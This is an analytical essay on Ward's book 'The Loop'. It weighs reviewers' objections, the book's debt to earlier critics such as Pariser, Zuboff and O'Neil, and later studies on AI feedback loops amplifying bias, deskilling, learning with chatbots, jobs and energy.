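Jocelyn also found it odd that Ward called the industry secretive, when most companies seemed to be "falling over themselves to publish their work". That reasonably described the research she was reading in 2021. OpenAI gave GPT-3's size and described its training data in a 2020 paper, but withheld the same details about GPT-4 in its 2023 report. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some companies still release strong models for anyone to download. Even in 2021, openness about research only partly answered Ward, because a gambler couldn't learn from a paper on training neural networks how a casino app had picked her out.

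### Whether repeated use narrows choice

Jocelyn's most important objection is that Ward speculates about narrowing where he needs studies. She wanted to know, for instance, what percentage of YouTube users search for something specific and how many let the next video play. She added that recommendations can help people with unusual tastes find obscure artists, and that being offered something doesn't change what a person likes. Another Goodreads reader, Richard Thompson, said that book and music recommendations had often led him to things he wouldn't otherwise have considered, especially after he picked something outside his usual range.

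Ward could be right about society even if these readers are right about themselves. Suppose one friend listens to folk and jazz and another to samba and hip-hop, and a music service steers both towards folk, jazz and pop. Each friend now hears three genres instead of two, but together they hear three instead of four. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (Gesnot, 2025), an independent researcher's survey, describes a similar result from a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which AI help made individual writers' stories more creative but more like one another. The survey also cites a 2025 study in which a text-suggestion system built on a Western language model pulled Indian writers towards Western styles. Both results concern writing with AI, so they support Ward's fear about culture more directly than his forecast about how people choose.

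Ward's website now says of the book, "Everything it warned about has since arrived." Later research supports parts of the mechanism the book describes, but not a claim that broad. The critics who reviewed the book in 2022 did not have this research.

The faces experiment by Glickman and Sharot is the closest laboratory version of the loop. They trained an AI on the 5,000 slightly biased answers from the first group, then had 50 new people do the task. The new people gave their own answer to each set of faces, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs. The table gives the share of sets judged "more sad", which should have been 50%. For the new people, it counts only the answers they gave before seeing the AI's.

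| Who judged the faces | "More sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53% |
| AI trained on their answers | 65% |
| New group before meeting the AI | 50% |
| New group, average while working with the AI | 56% |
| New group, last round with the AI | 61% |

The AI exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When nothing else in the data helps a system predict the answer, it does best by always picking the more common one. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the AI on random answers, 53% of them "sad", and the AI then labeled every set "sad". When they trained it on accurate answers with the same share "sad", it added no bias. People who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's did not become more biased.

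A second experiment, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen moved to the right, shows that the effect can be weak. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and after 30 rounds with it, people's own estimates had shifted by about two points. In a longer follow-up with 50 people, the shift averaged five points. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate, so contact with AI doesn't in itself harm judgment.

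The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When prompted for pictures of financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. Before and after seeing such pictures, a group of 100 people chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before and 38% after. People who saw abstract patterns instead did not choose him more often afterward.

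Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but in the faces experiment they followed it only from people to AI and back to people. They didn't train another AI on the newly biased answers, so they haven't shown that the bias would keep growing. They also leave open how long the bias lasts. And wrongly calling a face sad is different from having fewer things to choose from.

Awareness clearly isn't enough to protect people, but Ward's view that it offers little protection is too pessimistic. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), volunteers diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue, first with a biased AI and then alone. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer bad suggestions and picked up less of its bias than those told it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements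 mean the same thing. A general warning also helped in the second experiment, with 198 people. But in the third, with 243, people who had the AI's help made more mistakes than those who worked without it, even after a warning.

The best-known experiments on political opinion found that slanted video recommendations had little effect on people's views about policy. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they gave some people balanced recommendations and others politically slanted ones. The result counts against the idea that a feed can quickly push people to extremes, but the experiments were short, and Ward predicts a change over a generation. The experiments also measured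 political attitudes, which can stay the same while someone watches a smaller range of videos.

A direct test of Ward's forecast would have to run much longer. Researchers could give some users of a music service ordinary recommendations for a year, give others none, and then count how many genres each group searched for unprompted. If the users who got recommendations searched for fewer genres, this would be the kind of study Jocelyn asked for.

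## How much the book added to earlier technology criticism

Nicholas's complaint in the *Washington Post* was partly about timing. In the part of his review on NetGalley, he wrote that the backlash against technology began in books, and named two that shifted public opinion: Eli Pariser's *The Filter Bubble* and Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. By 2022 such ideas had spread to Netflix documentaries, bipartisan bills and a *Space Jam* film with a villain called Al-G Rhythm. Nicholas asked what critics of technology should write about next, now that people were listening. He thought Ward had taken the easy course of following the trend, and that *The Loop* showed technology criticism "calcifying into a mainstream genre".

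Nicholas adds in the closing lines, on Book Marks, that the earlier authors considered things from all angles, while Ward "rides the new status quo they helped establish". This is too kind to the earlier authors. In *Book Review*, a long assessment of Zuboff for a management journal, Hafermalz (2021) found that Zuboff gave little weight to good experiences of technology, such as keeping up with family on WhatsApp. The charge that Ward had nothing new to say is harder to rebut.

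### Pariser and the filter bubble

Pariser, a former director of the campaign group MoveOn.org, published his book in 2011. It is the closest forerunner of *The Loop*, even in its vocabulary. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, he describes the software behind personalized websites as "prediction engines" that keep refining a theory of what each person will do and want next. Everyone ends up in a filter bubble, a private world of information that they don't choose to enter, and they can't see what it leaves out. In another extract, *Escaping the Filter Bubble*, he warns that past clicks will determine what people see next, until they are stuck in "an endless you-loop".

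That covers most of Ward's third loop, and it was published eleven years before his book. Pariser also drew on psychology. CUNY's *The Filter Bubble*, a university course outline, lists present bias (preferring a reward now to a better one later) and persuasion profiles among the topics of his chapter on the you-loop. A persuasion profile records which appeals work on a particular person, so that a shop can tell one customer that stock is running low and another that the product is popular. Pariser also borrowed the law professor Yochai Benkler's argument that people can direct their own lives only if they know about a range of options, and that a company that filters those options therefore gains some control over their lives.

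Pariser wrote mainly about news, search and shopping, whereas Ward extends the argument to bail, hiring and automated weapons. Ward also predicts a different kind of harm that would remain after the filter was removed. Suppose a music service switches off its recommendations for someone who has heard little but folk for five years. If the filter was the whole problem, the listener will start exploring again and hear a wider range of music, but Ward's argument implies that they will have forgotten how to look for it.

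Ward could have anticipated one objection to The Loop, because critics had already raised it against Pariser's book. A reviewer for the libertarian magazine Reason wrote that Pariser discussed what would follow from his core assumptions but "never establishes that those assumptions are true", and called Google "the world's greatest serendipity machine". Richard Thompson and Jocelyn, the deep-learning engineer, made much the same objection to Ward's account of recommendations. Their complaint is stronger than Nicholas's, since repeating a warning is no great fault, but Ward had a decade to look for the evidence that Pariser lacked.

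### Zuboff and surveillance capitalism

Surveillance capitalism is Zuboff's name for business built on collecting behavioural data to predict and shape what people do. As Hafermalz explains it, a company such as Google records clicks, searches and shopping patterns and uses some of this data to improve its service, which Zuboff does not object to. She calls the rest "behavioural surplus", which the company turns into predictions that other businesses will pay for. A prediction is worth more if it comes true, and the surest way to achieve that is to steer people. The makers of the game Pokémon Go, for example, took money from businesses and guided players to their premises.

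Ward's second loop is close to Zuboff's argument, which is much more detailed. She interviewed 52 data scientists and spent seven years on the research. But Hafermalz had several reservations about Zuboff's account, and some of them show where Ward adds something. She thought Zuboff explained people's acceptance of surveillance almost entirely as the result of cunning by companies. Ward starts instead with people who take the shortcut because shortcuts feel good. Hafermalz also wanted a plain account of what the systems consist of and where they fail, and to hear more from the people they affect. Ward attempts the plain account with his room of dogs and cows, although Jocelyn's list of errors limits the credit he can take for it. He does better at including the people affected, because he interviewed gamblers and divorced parents at length.

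Hafermalz also warned that calling these systems all-powerful could help the companies sell them. That criticism applies equally to Ward's claim that people will "irresistibly follow" decision-guidance systems. In 2018 advertisers sued Facebook, alleging that it had exaggerated how many people their advertisements could reach, and a former employee compared the figure to "a made-up PR number".

### O'Neil and scoring systems

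O'Neil, who reviewed *The Loop*, had written a forerunner of it, *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), about software that scores teachers, job applicants, borrowers and defendants. Her book also discusses PredPol, the policing program that Ward later observed on a ride-along. Paul Ohm's *Inspecting Big Data's Warheads* (2017), a review of her book for the legal site Jotwell, lists her three marks of a dangerous algorithm as opacity, scale and harm, and identifies feedback as a key insight of her book.

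Her main example is the testing of schoolteachers. A school that uses pupils' results to find topics they haven't understood can change its lessons and see whether the next results improve. A district that uses the same results to fire the bottom 5% of its teachers doesn't learn whether it fired the right ones. If it has 1,000 teachers, it will fire 50 whether or not the test measures good teaching, and it will never see how those 50 would have taught the following year.

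Ward covers most of the same cases as O'Neil and shares her suspicion of scores that nobody can inspect. O'Neil focuses mostly on harm to the people whom the software judges, while Ward also worries about harm to the people who use the scores. In his summary for the Next Big Idea Club, he writes that through over-reliance "we won't know how to make those decisions" without software.

O'Neil was well placed to notice repetition, since she had followed this literature for a decade. In *Filter Bubble* (2012), a post on her blog mathbabe, she said she had enjoyed Pariser's book but called the idea that Google could publish its search algorithm without losing market share "just plain silly". The excerpt from her review of Ward does not complain of repetition, which counts a little in his favour.

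### Persuasive technology

Persuasive technology is designed to change people's attitudes or behaviour. The Stanford researcher B. J. Fogg coined the original term, "persuasive computing", in the early 1990s and published a book on the subject, *Persuasive Technology*, in 2003. According to a magazine article reposted in Climateer Investing's *Persuasive technologies surround us, and they're growing smarter* (2015), companies had by then gone further, using data on customers' behaviour to design products that form new habits.

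*Hooked*, a 2014 manual by Nir Eyal with Ryan Hoover, describes Ward's second loop from the point of view of someone building it. The cycle starts with a trigger, such as a notification. The user takes an easy action, gets a reward that varies from one time to the next, and then adds something, perhaps a photo or a comment, that gives them a reason to return. The cover advertises more than 200,000 copies sold and recommends the book to anyone who cares about "driving customer engagement". One Goodreads reader had often met the same psychology in writing that was morally neutral or in favour of using it for business, and liked *The Loop* for treating it differently.

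Eyal later wrote *Indistractable*, a guide to controlling one's own attention, which Fortune's *A tale of two books* (2020) discusses. Ward has less faith in self-control and looks to the courts instead.

Critics had also discussed the role of machines before Ward. NYU Stern's *Professor Adam Alter shares insights on how programmers design addictive digital feedback loops* (2018) quotes Alter, who wrote *Irresistible*, on how a game company might choose a quest. It gives five million players a mission to save someone and another five million a mission to find an artifact, then keeps whichever version brings more people back. After enough rounds, the game is hard to put down, and nobody at the company needs to know why. Ward modestly extends this account, in which people still invent the quests, to systems that find the pattern themselves.

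Even Ward's subtitle had a precedent. Vivek Wadhwa and Alex Salkever's *Your Happiness Was Hacked* (2018) opens with a chapter called "How Technology Removes Our Choices".

### Whether the combination is new

Ward's defenders mostly concede that the book's individual ideas are not new. A Goodreads reader called David wrote that this was "not the first book addressing the dangers" but liked its "unique approach" of three concentric loops, in which autonomous technology turns the methods of business and politics against human habits. Another reader found the looping mechanisms unclear and complained that Ward never explains the title. A third called much of the book a "recompilation" of other people's research, though he had read only two chapters by then and most of his very long review is about Ward's politics.

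Thompson defended the book more specifically. He found its account of companies exploiting irrationality "pretty standard" but thought Ward went beyond it in discussing reasoning and values.

Thompson credits Ward with showing that slow, deliberate thought (System 2) often invents excuses for the errors of fast, intuitive thought (System 1). Someone might buy a car for its looks and then justify the purchase by its fuel economy. People can justify trusting AI in the same way, reasoning that it must decide well because clever people built it and it runs on mathematics and huge amounts of data. This weakens the usual advice to stop and think. But Kahneman had already described System 2 as more of an apologist for System 1 than a critic of it, so Ward's contribution is to apply the point to machines.

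Thompson notes that many reformers want to give AI humanity's moral code. Ward answers that people may not act on the values they want to have. A manager may sincerely believe in equal treatment and still favour men, and software trained on that manager's decisions will favour men too. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to fix AI by making it more human, but researchers had already demonstrated a version of it. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues reported in *Science* that software trained on ordinary web text linked European American names with pleasant words more than it did African American names, much as people do on the Implicit Association Test.

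Scholars had also already linked the psychology to the data. The law professor Ryan Calo argued in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) that companies could now discover, and even trigger, the weaknesses of individual consumers. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum described how such worries spread from shopping to elections after 2016. Nicholas could have cited both papers against Ward.

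Combining known findings is still a contribution if the combination supports a claim that the separate findings don't. The best candidate for such a claim is in Nicholas's summary of the loop, where dependence on AI "drives our thoughtlessness, which in turn makes us more dependent on AI". Both halves of that claim had been made before. Nicholas Carr had argued in *The Glass Cage* (2014) that automation wears away the skills of pilots, doctors and Inuit hunters who navigate by GPS. But Carr's loss of skill and Pariser's filter are worse together than either is alone, because the filter narrows a person's options, their unused skill of choosing fades, and they then need the filter more.

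That connection makes *The Loop* more than a summary of earlier work. It is also the part Ward supports least, so he deserves credit for a good hypothesis and for bringing scattered work to general readers. Nicholas, who knew the field, rightly found most of the material familiar, but he was wrong that readers could learn nothing from how Ward connected it.

### The claim to foresight

ChatGPT had made AI widely discussed by the time the paperback came out. Hachette released the American edition on 3 October 2023 and the British one on 26 October, and changed "How Technology" in the subtitle to "How AI". Hachette's web description of the paperback warns of "narrowed choices and lost skills", while the Goodreads description of the January 2022 edition mentions only choices.

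Ward now opens his page about the book with "I called it early". He says he forecast "a spiral of mania, eroded skills, and lost choices", and he advertises a new foreword on what the book got right. He gives no date for the foreword, and Hachette's page for the 2023 paperback doesn't mention one.

Friendly interviewers agree with Ward. In *How AI Futures, Authoritarianism, & Behavioral Science Fit Together*, the host of Urgent Futures calls him "consistently early and right". The notes to a Keen On America interview, three years after the book's publication, call him only "moderately vindicated". According to the notes, Ward considers the advice on fighting back the weakest section of his book and now fears people will become too stupid to appreciate what they have lost.

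A forecast deserves credit only if the forecaster made it beforehand and in terms that could have turned out false. The forecast of "mania" meets neither condition well, because it is vague and Ward's 2022 five-point summary of the book doesn't mention it. The forecast that people would lose skills meets them better. Jocelyn's October 2021 review quotes Ward's fear that people will "no longer know what we like or how to make choices", so Ward had written this more than a year before ChatGPT was released, regardless of what Hachette put in its descriptions.

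The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done in the three months after.

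| Examinations | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its arrival | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its arrival | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its arrival | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is larger than chance would easily produce, and it fits the idea that doctors had begun to rely on the software. But the last row shows that doctors using the AI also fell short of their old rate, which they should have beaten if the AI helps. Perhaps their skills had slipped so far that the AI couldn't make up the difference. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were busier. Budzyń and colleagues didn't randomize exposure to AI, so they can't rule these explanations out.

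Randomized experiments give firmer evidence about learners. For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students a chatbot for mathematics practice. Those students scored 48% higher in practice than classmates without one, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, found a similar result among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the rest. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas did better than those who had it write the code.

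These students and programmers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. Their results are still relevant to Ward's forecast because he was writing about a change over a generation or two, and a skill can disappear from a society if the young never learn it. A larger limitation is that nobody in these studies was choosing what to like or whom to trust. The colonoscopy result fits Ward's warning about institutions that can no longer decide without software, but it offers little evidence about the listener who has forgotten samba. The hint-giving chatbot shows that software design can prevent much of the damage.

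The forecast was also not especially daring. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because heavy use of autopilot could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft. Ward gave his warning before the public met this kind of AI in ChatGPT, but after Carr and the aviation regulators had given theirs.

### Jobs and energy

Mayday Bookstore's reviewer accuses Ward of overlooking both the jobs that AI destroys and the electricity it consumes. The criticism about jobs is slightly unfair. The same reviewer calls Ward "very conscious" of profit's role in substituting AI for humans, and Ward raises a labour question when he asks about police departments that stop paying detectives overtime. But in his 2022 summary, Ward mentions the need for "fewer employees" only in passing, as an example of a problem that AI makes easier.

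Both subjects have since become central to arguments about AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used American payroll records to find that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. They couldn't show that AI caused all of the decline. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and expected that to more than double by 2030. AI accounts for only part of this consumption.

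Leaving out electricity is easy to defend in a book about how people make decisions. Leaving out jobs is a flaw, because they bear directly on Ward's forecast. Junior lawyers learn to judge contracts by reading hundreds of dull ones. If a firm gives that reading to software and stops hiring juniors, its senior lawyers may keep their skills, but in twenty years the firm will have nobody to replace them.
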